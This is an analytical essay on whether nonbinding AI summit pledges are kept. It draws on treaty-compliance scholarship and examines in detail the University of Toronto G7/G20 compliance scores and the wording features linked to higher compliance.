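# Do nonbinding international AI summit pledges get kept?

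## What a nonbinding pledge is and what it means to keep one

Since 2023 governments have met roughly once a year at international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the Bletchley declaration as the first major declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Companies have made promises too, especially the few that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. None of these promises is a treaty. They are nonbinding pledges, meaning public promises by a government or company that no court or treaty body can enforce. International lawyers call them soft law.

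At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a document saying how a company will measure severe risks from its models and what it will do if those risks pass set thresholds. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) cite this promise in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* as a sign that regular summits turn discussion into firm commitments.

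One could judge whether the companies kept the Seoul pledge in three ways. The first is to check whether they had published a framework on their websites by the day the Paris summit opened. The second is to ask whether they published it because of Seoul. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the summit can hardly have been the reason. The third is to ask whether severe risks from AI models are lower than they would otherwise have been. A company could pass the first test even if the results of the other two were unclear or bad.

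### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance is conduct that matches a promise, whatever the cause. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or outcomes that the promise caused. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, argues that people who study treaties constantly confuse the two, and that compliance figures on their own are close to meaningless. He also notes that "effective" can mean that a rule changed behavior, that the underlying problem improved, or that the rule met its policy goals. He chooses changed behavior because so many things influence a large international problem that nobody can reliably isolate one agreement's effect on it. The same choice makes sense for AI, where there is no agreed measure of total risk.

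The third term is depth, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

The same pledge can score very differently on compliance, depth and effectiveness. Suppose Country A emits 100 units of some pollutant, and a law it has already passed will bring that down to 95 next year. At a summit it promises a 5% cut, and the next year it emits 95. It has complied fully, but the depth of its promise is zero (95 expected, 95 promised), and so is the effectiveness (95 expected, 95 emitted). Country B also emits 100 and has no plans to change. It promises a 20% cut but manages only 12%, ending at 88. Country B broke its promise, so it would rank below A on promises kept, but the depth of its promise was 20 units and, if nothing else pushed emissions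 down, the effectiveness was 12.

Nobody observes what would have happened without the pledge, so Downs and his co-authors suggest two crude estimates, either the situation on the day of signing or the trend in the years before. Country A shows why the choice matters. Its promise looks 5 units deep when measured from the day of signing, but an analyst who knew about the law would put the depth at zero. An analyst who relied on past trends might miss the law altogether.

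Real agreements resemble both countries. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly the level the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect but, by Raustiala's reckoning, effectiveness was close to zero. Even some of that compliance was false, as evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. After the Soviet economy collapsed, its successor states met many environmental commitments without trying, because the factories had stopped. Los Angeles is the opposite case. In the late 1980s the city could break the federal ozone limit on about 180 days a year, and by 1999 the estimate was under 60. It was still out of compliance, but few people would say the Clean Air Act had done nothing.

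A change in the rules occasionally works something like an experiment. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists going above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first few months, which suggests the limit had been holding back only a small group of drivers. AI summits offer few comparisons that clear, so judgments about their effects rest mostly on reconstructing what a government or company had planned beforehand.

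### How soft is soft law?

Scholars disagree about where soft law begins. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, report that many lawyers simply divide binding from nonbinding agreements, while some reject the term "soft law" altogether, on the ground that law is binding by definition. Others prefer a sliding scale, and the most useful one for AI pledges comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*. They rate agreements on three dimensions:

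- **Obligation**: whether the commitment legally binds those who make it.
- **Precision**: how clearly the text fixes what they must do.
- **Delegation**: how much authority third parties, such as courts or international agencies, have to interpret and apply it.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is highly binding and precise, and gives outsiders a lot of authority. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is binding and precise, but gives outsiders little authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is fairly precise but explicitly nonbinding. The Group of Seven (G7), the club of large, rich democracies, rates low on all three measures, as do spheres of influence. By these measures, a broad summit declaration like Bletchley's probably belongs next to the G7. The Seoul promise, which names a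 document and sets a deadline, is closer to Helsinki.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance and stringency out of their definition, so that researchers could ask whether harder law leads to better compliance instead of assuming it. A nonbinding declaration can have the same content as a treaty, word for word. A precise rule also doesn't necessarily require more change than a vague one. If drivers normally do 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 below their usual speed, the vague rule gets them down to 40, while a precise limit of 55 changes nothing. Still, vagueness usually helps the party that wants to do less, because those who interpret international rules are mostly those the rules are supposed to constrain. Abbott and colleagues add that some treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance with them.

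### Why governments choose it

Negotiators often want a text to be nonbinding. Such a text is quicker to agree on because it can skip ratification. It leaves governments in control of their own policy and lets them sign without resolving differences that would block a binding text. It also suits problems that nobody yet understands well, because the parties can revise their promises as they learn. Most of this applies to AI, where a rule written for this year's models may make little sense for next year's. Velasco and colleagues consider it a strength that the summits met regularly without a formal structure, though they want a more settled structure from now on.

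*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) adds two less obvious reasons states choose nonbinding agreements. Sometimes all parties gain from doing the same thing, and naming the common standard is enough to get them to follow it. In other cases, they expect some breaches whether or not the agreement is binding. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them as well as the one that broke the rule, so a nonbinding agreement can leave everyone better off even if it deters less.

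A nonbinding pledge is less credible than a binding one. Guzman (2003) lists three ways for states to make a promise more believable: give it the form of a treaty, require disputes to go to a third party, or set up monitoring. Each gives a state more to lose by breaking the agreement. A nonbinding pledge by definition lacks the form of a treaty, but it can include monitoring, and some soft-law schemes have quite a lot of it.

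### Does a good record mean anything?

Most people who have studied international agreements think states keep them fairly well. They have long disagreed about why, and the answer matters a good deal for how to interpret a record of kept promises.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, hold that states have a general propensity to comply. They treat this as a working assumption because they doubt anyone could measure compliance well enough to prove it. Iraq, for example, respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes think the assumption is plausible because officials have limited time, so they tend to follow an existing rule instead of weighing its costs and benefits each time. Governments can decline to sign what they dislike, and years of negotiation shape both the text and their view of their own interests. Officials also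 feel that law obliges them.

When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes look for causes other than bad faith. The text may be ambiguous. A 1972 treaty on missile defense required certain radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometers from the border. It was debatable whether the text allowed this. Or the state may lack capacity. A government that promises to cut sulfur dioxide by 30% does not run most of the power plants and cars that emit it, so it has to pass a law, write regulations and enforce them. Social and economic change also takes time, and a country halfway through it can look as if it is in breach. On this view, the remedies are clearer wording, help for states that struggle to comply, and openness about what each state is doing.

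Downs and his co-authors accept that compliance is high but argue that we learn little from it. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more in her own district than in a better-funded one, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which agreements to sign, and will rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. This selection effect makes compliance look high, because parties promise only what they already meant to do.

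They back this up with a model of two countries that each start with 100% tariffs and are tempted to cheat on any deal to lower them. Each country keeps to the deal because cheating would bring the high tariffs back for a while. A 5% cut holds if the threatened punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a punishment that never ends cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Different assumptions would change these figures but not the general point that agreements demanding more need more enforcement, at least where each side would gain by cheating.

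The historical evidence is more mixed than the model. Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, and cite economists who concluded that it formalized reductions polluters were already prepared to make. Velasco and colleagues cite the same protocol as a success from which AI summits can learn. The best case for Downs and colleagues is probably oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to more than thirty times the limit. The rules then began requiring special ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. But a missing tank is much easier to spot than a nighttime discharge, so the case supports monitoring as well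 as punishment.

They also concede that a few deep arms control treaties held without much enforcement, although the end of the Soviet Union makes those examples harder to interpret. They grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. And they say their argument "fizzles" if governments seldom have much to gain by cheating.

Both camps were writing about binding treaties, so neither view applies neatly to AI pledges. Chayes and Chayes's view rests partly on a sense of legal obligation, which nonbinding pledges lack, and summit texts do not go through years of negotiation. The rest of their view implies that most AI pledges will be kept, that failures will mostly involve vague terms and signatories with few staff, and that late delivery will be more common than defiance. Better drafting and regular reporting should help.

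Downs and his co-authors would expect an equally high average rate of compliance, but they would attribute it to easy promises. In their view, companies and governments will keep promises that require little of them, such as publishing a document they had already half written. They will rarely make promises that could delay a product launch while a rival goes ahead, and without a penalty they will tend to break them. An overall compliance rate therefore cannot settle the dispute, so the informative cases are the pledges that were hard to keep.

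The selection effect depends on signatories caring whether they are caught breaking their word. If a summit pledge is very easy to make and breaking it has few consequences, a government may promise things it has no real plan to do, and compliance will be low. Chayes and Chayes themselves acknowledge that states sometimes sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of carrying them out.

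### The summits and company pledges since 2023

- **July 2023, Washington:** seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **September 2023, Washington:** eight more companies join the White House commitments.
- **October 2023:** G7 leaders back a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, under what they call the Hiroshima Process.
- **November 2023, Bletchley Park:** governments at the AI Safety Summit sign the Bletchley Declaration.
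- **May 2024, Seoul:** companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and governments issue statements of their own.
- **February 2025, Paris:** France hosts the AI Action Summit.
- **February 2026, New Delhi:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit.

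## How G7 and G20 promises are scored, and the record since 1975

The University of Toronto has the longest-running record of whether governments keep nonbinding pledges. Its G7 Research Group, a volunteer network of scholars, students and professionals, has reported on G7 promises every year since 1996. Since 2008 a sister group has done the same for the Group of Twenty (G20), which also includes large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. The AI summit declarations resemble G7 communiqués more than treaties, so these scores are the obvious benchmark for them.

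Both groups use the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), written at the same university. A promise from the G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, illustrates the rules. It begins, "We will develop a roadmap to promote standards-based markets for critical minerals." Critical minerals are materials, such as lithium, that industry depends on and only a few countries supply.

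### From a sentence to a commitment

Coders first search the communiqué for commitments, which must pass several tests. A commitment must be discrete, with its own action or goal, and it must concern the future. It must be precise enough to measure, which excludes "peace" and "prosperity" but admits "growth", because economists measure growth by GDP. It must also commit the members themselves or bodies they control, so a statement of what NATO should do can count as a G7 commitment.

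The remaining test is whether the sentence binds the leaders politically, which depends mostly on the verb. "Will", "pledge" and "commit" qualify, while "welcome", "urge" and "note" do not, and "support" and "encourage" depend on the context. The minerals sentence easily passes all five tests.

Some counting rules raise the total. A pledge to import less energy through conservation and through new energy sources counts as two commitments because it has two instruments. A promise that leaders repeat from an earlier summit counts again, on the theory that it would otherwise lapse. Kananaskis produced 148 commitments according to the final report on that summit and 150 according to the manual.

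### Choosing about twenty

Scoring every promise would take far more people than the groups have. Each year they decide how many they can handle, given the number of volunteers and the information available, and then pick that many "priority commitments". They picked 20 of the 148 commitments from Kananaskis. Leaders made a record 698 at Hiroshima in 2023, so a list of 20 would cover about 3% of them.

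The Global Governance Program asks the people who select promises for scoring to consider importance first. They should choose at least two promises from each of the summit's main themes and at least one from each summit document that contains commitments, and their selection should cover the economy, security and social policy. Only then may they consider whether governments can fulfill a promise within a year, whether reliable information exists, and whether a scoring guide is available or easy to write.

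### Writing the rubric and finding the evidence

The director of compliance studies drafts all the guides, one for each chosen promise, to keep them consistent. Each guide contains the promise's text, a breakdown of its parts, some background, and a description of what earns each score. The group's chair, managers and partners in Moscow review the draft.

In 2010, for example, G20 leaders promised to speed up strong measures on hedge funds, credit rating agencies and derivatives traded outside exchanges, in an internationally consistent and nondiscriminatory way. A government scored −1 if it introduced no new measures, 0 if it introduced "few" new policies without the international consistency, and +1 if it introduced internationally consistent new policies on transparency and oversight. The scoring criteria did not specify how many policies counted as "few".

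Analysts then collect evidence for two to five months. They look first at government press releases, then at international organizations, then at major news outlets, using only online sources so that readers can check them. They judge the evidence as a whole instead of adding up points. If a government has done a great deal, about eight relevant actions spread across the year are enough for full marks.

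Promises that run for several years need a further rule, since the scoring period lasts only from one summit to the next. If leaders promise in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025, the first year's share is $20 billion, and each member owes a part of that in proportion to its GDP. (Elsewhere in the manual, the Program tells analysts not to divide financial promises into equal yearly amounts, and recommends steady percentage growth instead.)

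### From three points to a percentage

Each member receives +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for no progress or acting against the promise. Each G7 promise gets eight scores because the European Union is a member alongside the seven countries.

For the minerals roadmap, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, list these scores:

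| Canada | France | Germany | Italy | Japan | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eight scores add up to −3, for an average of −0.375, which the report rounds to −0.38. To convert this to a percentage, the group adds 1 (0.625), divides by 2 (0.3125) and multiplies by 100, which gives 31%, the lowest score of the 20.

The group converts its scores to percentages because few people are used to a scale from −1 to +1, but the percentages are easy to misread. None of the members fully complied and three scored 0%, yet their overall score of 31% sounds as if they did about a third of the work. If every government had started work on the roadmap and none had finished, the score would have been 50%. Kirton and Rapson acknowledge in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* that a 0 on the original scale, which converts to 50%, may stand for much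 more than half of what a government promised.

Scoring eight members on each of the 20 Kananaskis promises gives 160 scores, of which 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and nine were −1. The average is +0.61, or 80%, but members fully kept their promises in only 66% of cases.

### The record

The same report gives final scores for five summits:

| Summit | Average score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Cornwall, 2021 | +0.81 | 90% |
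| Elmau, 2022 | +0.81 | 90% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | +0.91 | 96% |
| Apulia, 2024 | +0.83 | 92% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | +0.61 | 80% |

John Kirton, who directs the research groups, puts average compliance since 1975 at 78%. In *The History of the G7 and Canada* (Kirton 2025), the European Union has the highest score among the members at 88%, followed by the United Kingdom at 86%. The United States has 81%, and Italy has the lowest score at 67%.

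The G20's average is lower. Kirton and Rapson put it at 71% for summits from 2008 to 2018, based on 5,407 scores for 277 promises. The European Union and the United Kingdom again did best, at 85%, and Saudi Arabia did worst, at 56%. Promises on macroeconomic policy averaged 80%, compared with 67% each for trade and development.

A stricter measure is the share of promises that governments met in full. Rapson and Kirton, in *AI for Global Governance*, put it at 62% for the G7 and 54% for the G20. The averages are higher because partial compliance earns half credit. The shares and averages cover only roughly the same promises. If they matched exactly, about 32% of G7 scores would be partial and 6% would be failures, while about 12% of G20 scores would be failures.

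To judge whether 78% is good, the Global Governance Program suggests comparing it with how often governments keep election promises. Political scientists at Laval University in Quebec found that Canadian governments elected between 2004 and 2011 had fulfilled an average of 33% of theirs after one year and 72% by the end of their terms. The methods differ, and parties write campaign promises for about four years, not one. Still, the comparison suggests that G7 leaders are either unusually reliable about keeping summit promises or unusually careful about making them.

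The record also includes few scored promises from the early summits. In the yearly figures accompanying *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton 2026), no summit before 1996 has more than four scored promises, and several have none. The 1996 summit has 24. An "all-time" average therefore mostly reflects the past three decades.

### A much lower score for the first fifteen summits

The Toronto method grew out of work by the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, who scored 209 economic promises that G7 leaders made from 1975 to 1989. The average score was 0.317, which means leaders delivered roughly a third of what they promised, according to Kokotsis and Daniels (1999) in *G8 Summits and Compliance*. Compliance was highest on trade and energy. The two promises on exchange rates scored −0.70, so currencies moved largely opposite to what leaders had promised.

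Von Furstenberg and Daniels mostly scored outcomes, while the Toronto groups mainly score what governments do. A government that promises lower inflation and raises taxes to get it has acted, but inflation may not fall. In one version of von Furstenberg and Daniels's data, 80 of 203 promises concerned inflation and only ten were direct policy measures, such as passing a particular budget. Those ten scored slightly worse than the rest (0.279 against 0.309), even though governments control such measures directly, but ten is too few to conclude much.

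The two scales also differ, though both run from −1 to +1. Von Furstenberg and Daniels used every value in between, and their zero means that nothing was delivered. If a government promised to cut inflation by two percentage points, a one-point cut would score about 0.5 on their scale, no change would score 0, and a rise would score below 0. On the Toronto scale, 0 means the work is partly done, and a government that does nothing gets −1.

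This makes the published percentages easy to misread. Kokotsis and Daniels report a score of 0.317 as 32%, but the current Toronto formula would convert it to 66%. Kirton gives 66% as the average for 1975 to 1989, probably from that conversion, while the table in the same text gives 43% for those years, based on 20 scored promises. Of the three figures, 66% is the hardest to defend, because promises that achieved nothing would average 0 on the economists' scale, and the formula would convert that to 50%.

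Ella Kokotsis later scored Canada and the United States on 83 environment and development promises from 1988 to 1995, using only −1, 0 and +1. The average was 0.43, which she and Daniels print as 43%, but today's formula would make it 72%. They warn against comparing this result directly with the earlier study, which used a different scale. The apparent rise from 32% in the 1980s to 78% overall is therefore poor evidence that G7 leaders have become more reliable.

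Unlike the Toronto reports, von Furstenberg and Daniels also tried to estimate how ambitious the promises were. They compared the promises with economic forecasts that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, had issued shortly before each summit. A forecast roughly shows what would have happened without the pledge, so the gap between the two measures the pledge's ambition.

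They then tested whether the summits had neither ambition nor effect, in which case the scores should average about zero. The average in this data was 0.307, more than four times the standard error of 0.070. Kokotsis and Daniels conclude that the promises were ambitious and that compliance was low but positive. The test shows only that the summits had ambition, effect or both. Still, it is some evidence against the view that G7 leaders promise only what is already going to happen.

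### How far to trust the scores

The main limitation of the Toronto scores is that they measure compliance, not effectiveness. The Global Governance Program defines compliance as conscious new or altered effort after the summit, but also says that a government that fulfills a promise by chance can count as complying. In the previous section's hypothetical example, Country A would score +1 even though its promise changed nothing, while Country B would probably score 0 because it missed its target, even though its promise cut pollution.

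Action taken before the summit normally earns no credit, except when a government has already done everything the promise asks. If leaders pledge to ratify a treaty, a member that ratified it years ago gets +1 as long as it does not withdraw. The Program reasons that staying in is itself a decision, and that leaders presumably meant the pledge for members that had yet to ratify. This makes sense for recording which members are in line with the promise, but the +1 is not evidence that the summit influenced them.

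Loose wording has a similar effect. At Kananaskis leaders promised "actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", and all eight members scored +1. Any G7 government would probably do something in a year that fits that description. The standard score gives this promise the same weight as a demanding one, although in March 2026 Kirton proposed adjusting scores for ambition.

The Program warns that the same promise often appears in other international agreements or national speeches, so nobody can credit the G7 with an action without tracing each decision in detail. Analysts may give extra weight to an action if they find evidence linking it to the summit. Tracing all 160 cases from a single G7 summit would be a huge job for volunteers, so it is understandable that the Program does not require it. "78% compliance" therefore does not mean that 78% of promises made a difference.

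Missing evidence can lower a score, depending on which part of the manual an analyst follows. Under the main chapter on compliance, an analyst who has searched everywhere and found nothing must give −1 and list the sources searched. Under two appendices, the analyst must enter "N/A" and leave that member out of the average. If six G7 members fully comply and analysts find nothing on the other two, the score is 75% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

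The Program concedes that incomplete information probably lowers scores. This could lower the scores of governments that publish little online, and may explain part of the gap between G7 and G20 members. It cannot explain the high G7 average. Only nine of the 160 Kananaskis scores were −1, so even if all nine reflected missing evidence, removing them would raise the result by about five points.

The choice of promises probably pushes scores up, though by how much is unclear. The selection favors promises that governments can fulfill within a year and that leave a public trail. The Program says that reliable information makes its reports more accurate, and it ranks these considerations below importance and balance. Important promises may also be harder to keep, which would lower scores. The Program says the selection is not random. The simplest way to measure its effect would be to score a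 random sample of the 128 Kananaskis promises that nobody assessed.

The Program reports no test in which two analysts score the same government separately and compare results. Such a test would be useful because the rubrics rely on words like "few" and different analysts may cover different countries on the same promise. Some of the gap between Canada's 93% and Japan's 65% for Kananaskis, for example, could come from differences between scorers. The Program acknowledges that a three-point scale requires judgment, and that members can comply in such different ways that no single standard always fits.

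Its safeguards are a single author for the guides, review of drafts, footnotes for every fact and an open invitation to send corrections. Outsiders could run the missing test, since the G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Summit Compliance Data Sets by Issue, 1985-2013* (2015) contain scores for 425 promises.

The group's own revisions suggest that a summit's score can change a lot when it is based on few promises. In the table Kirton published in June 2025, the 1983 summit scores 22%, based on two promises. A year later, Kirton's table still has two scored promises for 1983, but the score is 50%. Either someone rescored them or different promises took their place. The 1996 summit, which already had 23 scored promises, rose by one point, from 71% to 72%, after the group added another.

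## Which features of G7 and G20 promises go with higher scores

The Toronto researchers also use their scores to look for wording and follow-up that make governments more likely to comply. They call a feature written into a promise that might affect compliance a compliance catalyst. The Global Governance Program defines more than 20 in its manual, and analysts mark each one as present (1) or absent (0). The ones that matter most here are:

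- **Timetable**: a deadline of a year or less ("by the next summit") or a longer one ("by 2030").
- **Target**: a number, a percentage or a pledge of full implementation.
- **Money mobilized**: a sum or a promise of more funding.
- **Ministers**: a task for a named group of ministers.
- **Institutional body**: a reference to an institution that the summit set up for the subject.
- **Remit mandate**: a promise that leaders will review progress at a later summit.

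"Catalyst" is a hopeful name, since several of these features go with lower scores.

### Dates, verbs and meetings at the G20

Kirton and Rapson ran a regression on the 5,407 scores behind their G20 average, which cover 277 promises from 2008 to 2018. The regression estimates how compliance differs with each of eight features of summits and promises while holding the others constant. It also controls for members' GDP and the year.

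Promises with a specific date scored about 15 percentage points lower than promises without one. For a promise that covers 20 members, that gap equals six members going from full to partial compliance. Promises with strongly binding verbs, such as "pledge" or "are determined to", scored about 12 points higher than promises with weak ones, such as "support". When G20 ministers met on the same subject, compliance was about 4 points higher. Promises that mentioned developing countries scored about 10 points lower.

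Kirton and Rapson advise leaders to use strong verbs and hold ministerial meetings. They suggest that meetings help governments share information and that strong language gives governments a shared sense of urgency. They think dates go with lower compliance because a date makes a promise harder to keep, but they do not advise leaving dates out, since leaders may have good reasons to include them.

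Some of these correlations are hard to interpret as causal. Compliance fell as summits made more promises, up to 236, and then rose. If the number of promises caused this, leaders planning 236 could improve compliance by making either more or fewer. Kirton and Rapson doubt that this would work, and suggest that leaders who work unusually well together may both make many promises and keep them. The verbs could also reflect a selection effect, if leaders write "pledge" when their governments already agree and "support" when they don't.

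The 5,407 scores also contain less information than that many independent scores would. Each promise has the same wording for all 20 or so members, so the result on dates is effectively based on 277 promises, and the results on whole summits are based on 13 summits. Kirton and Rapson do not mention correcting for this, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

Their model explains about 7% of the variance in scores, so it predicts individual scores poorly. They take the low figure as a sign that compliance may depend mostly on things outside the G20's control. That may be right, but the features could still have modest real effects. G20 scores vary so much that a strong verb that appeared in half of all promises and raised scores by 12 points would explain only about 3% of the variance.

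### Larger models and better predictions

Rapson and Kirton later modeled the probability that a member complies, using 5,994 scores for G7 promises and 7,940 for G20 promises, up to 2021. The published effects are percentages, almost certainly changes in the odds of complying, meaning the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying. For example, the effect for macroeconomic promises at the G20 is +110%, which cannot be a change in probability because raising the G20's 54% rate of full compliance by 110% gives more than 100%.

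A probability of 54% equals odds of 0.54 ÷ 0.46, or 1.17. Rapson and Kirton estimate that naming a date lowers the odds by 40%, to 0.70, which is a probability of 41%. The table converts the effects of the other features the same way, starting from 54% for the G20 and 62% for the G7. The resulting probabilities are rough, since each effect assumes that everything else stays the same.

| Feature | G20: effect on odds | G20: implied probability | G7: effect on odds | G7: implied probability |
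|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial meeting before the summit | +55% | 65% | +30% | 68% |
| Ministerial meeting after the summit | +49% | 64% | not listed | |
| Official-level body on the subject | not listed | | +22% | 67% |
| Member is the summit's host | +46% | 63% | +19% | 66% |
| Strongly binding language | +37% | 62% | not listed | |
| Multi-year timeframe | −37% | 43% | not listed | |
| Specific date | −40% | 41% | not listed | |
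| Money | −55% | 35% | not listed | |

In the G20 studies, involving money goes with the largest drop in a promise's score, and including a date goes with the next largest. Rapson and Kirton report neither feature for the G7. The two G20 studies share most of their data, so the newer one does not independently confirm the older.

All the features and economic conditions together account for 7.3% of the variance in G7 compliance and 8.3% in G20 compliance. These figures are McFadden's pseudo-R², which measures how much better a model predicts than the average rate alone. Someone who knew only that G7 members fully meet 62% of promises would typically give a probability of about 51% to what actually happened. The full G7 model raises that to about 54%. Rapson and Kirton say the remaining variance may come from unknown factors or be purely random.

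They also used an online tool to estimate which members will keep which promises, and tested it on scores they had held back. A logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, was right 67% of the time. A random forest, which here combines the votes of 500 decision trees, was right 88% of the time for the G7 and 86% for the G20.

Always guessing full compliance, the more common outcome, would be right 62% of the time for the G7 and 54% for the G20. Rapson and Kirton give a single accuracy figure for the logistic regression, which beats this baseline by 5 percentage points if the figure refers to the G7 and by 13 if it refers to the G20. The random forest beats the baseline by 26 points for the G7 and 32 for the G20.

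A random forest can pick up combinations of features that a simple regression misses, which may explain part of its lead. But the forest may also have had an unfair advantage if Rapson and Kirton split the scores at random. They do not say whether they kept all the scores for one promise together when they set some aside for testing. With a random split, the forest would have trained on most of the other members' scores for the promises it was tested on. This would help a great deal, because members tend to keep the same promises. Kirton and Cormier (2015), in *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments*, found that when one G7 member kept a promise, the others were 31 to 40 percentage points more likely to keep it too. A forest that matched a promise to one in its training data could have predicted a member's score from the other members' scores. The tool is meant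 for new summits, where those scores do not exist yet.

The fair test of the model is to predict compliance for whole summits that were not used to fit it. Rapson and Kirton published forecasts for the G20's 2023 summit in New Delhi, listing the 20 promises with the lowest predicted compliance, and anyone could now compare these with the group's later scores. Only three of the 20 promises name a date. A vague promise to support "policies that enable trade and investment" got a probability of 30–40%, so the subject of a promise evidently has a strong effect on the model's predictions.

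### Studies in which deadlines help

Smaller studies by the same researchers often find that deadlines improve compliance. In the original study, *Explaining Compliance with G8 Financial and Development Commitments* (2006), Kirton examined 42 promises on finance and related subjects from 1996 to 2004. (The G7 was called the G8 while Russia belonged to it.) He found that a timetable raised the score by 0.42 on the scale from −1 to +1, or 21 percentage points. A model with only the timetable and an adjustment for 2000, when compliance on finance was unusually low, explained more than 29% of the variance in scores.

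Kirton's paper lists every promise with its score, so readers can check the result. Without the three promises from 2000, the 11 with a timetable average 0.68 and the 28 without one average 0.24, a gap of 0.43 when calculated before rounding the averages. Including the 2000 promises changes the averages to 0.54 and 0.23 and narrows the gap to 0.31, mainly because one of them, a debt relief promise with a timetable, scored −1. More than a quarter of the gap therefore depends on how one treats that promise.

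The deadlines were also short. Five of the seven whose length Kirton gives were six months or less. Leaders probably set one-month deadlines mainly for steps that officials have nearly finished preparing.

Kirton and Cormier review several studies, including two of health promises, with samples of 30 and 35, and one of 39 climate promises. In both health studies, promises with a one-year timetable had higher compliance, and in the larger one, promises with a multi-year timetable had lower compliance. The climate study found that prominent placement in the communiqué helped and that timetables did not matter. Kirton and Cormier still advise leaders to put one-year timetables in their climate promises.

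Later climate figures give that advice little support. Warren (2021), in *Improving G7 Performance on Climate Change*, reports average compliance of 74% for climate promises with a one-year timetable, 72% for those with a multi-year one, and 73% for all 92 promises scored. These differences are small, given that one member out of eight moving from partial to full compliance raises a promise's score by 6 points. Warren also recommends one-year benchmarks, partly to keep governments on course for climate targets due in 2050, which is a good reason regardless of the scores.

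Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021), in *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments*, report higher compliance with G20 climate promises that had deadlines of six months or less. Their research group had scored only 37 G20 climate promises, so few can have had such short deadlines. Their comparison of verbs also used a small G20 sample. Seven promises with strong verbs averaged 77% compliance, and 14 with weak verbs averaged 67%. In the larger G7 sample, the gap was only 3 points (75% against 72%).

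The group still treats deadlines as a good sign for compliance. In *G7 France*, a book for the 2026 summit in Evian, Pirzada (2026) reports 76% compliance for climate promises with a one-year or multi-year deadline and recommends specific deadlines. In the same book, Dobson (2026) reports 90% for development promises with a one-year deadline, the same as for promises that mention development more broadly, and Kokotsis (2026) urges clear deadlines on energy. After the summit, Kirton counted the compliance catalysts in its 172 promises as an early indication of how well governments would comply. He found 28, including eight precise deadlines, five of them for a year or less.

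The length of the deadline may explain some of the disagreement. Short deadlines go with higher scores in the small studies, while longer ones go with lower scores in one health study and in the large G20 model. The G7 and G20 may also differ, since the evidence in favor of deadlines comes mostly from the G7. Some of the results may also be due to chance. A researcher who tests 20 features unrelated to scores at the usual 5% threshold should expect one of them to look significant, and this can easily happen with samples of 30 to 40 promises.

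### Ministers and official bodies

Follow-up within the G7 and G20 is more consistently linked to higher compliance, although most of the effects are small. Ministerial meetings go with higher compliance in both G20 studies and in Rapson and Kirton's G7 model. Warren found that G7 climate compliance averaged 77% in the 20 years when environment ministers met and 69% in the 16 years when they didn't. She also found that climate promises were 33% more likely to have higher compliance in a year when the G7 created an official-level body on the subject, and 20% more likely the year after.

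Kirton and Cormier reached a more cautious conclusion. Across 2,765 scores, ministerial meetings had no effect on their own. They went with higher compliance, by 2 or 3 percentage points, only when the G7 also had a formal accountability mechanism, an official process for tracking its own promises. For promises on sustainable development, the estimate was 25 points. That estimate is shaky because it is significant only at the 10% level and its model does not predict scores significantly better than chance. The two models that cover all promises explain less than 1% of the variance in scores.

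In at least one study, Kirton's analysis of 42 finance promises, those that referred to a G8 body had lower scores. This made him suspect that such bodies let leaders leave the work to someone else, but the effect disappeared when he removed the year 2000.

Ministers meet and leaders create working groups on subjects that governments care about that year, and governments may comply better on those subjects anyway. Warren gives an example of how such a link can disappear. G7 climate compliance seemed to rise and fall with G20 climate compliance in the same year, as if one group were influencing the other, but the effect was no longer significant once researchers adjusted for the upward trend in both groups' compliance.

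### Why precise promises may score worse

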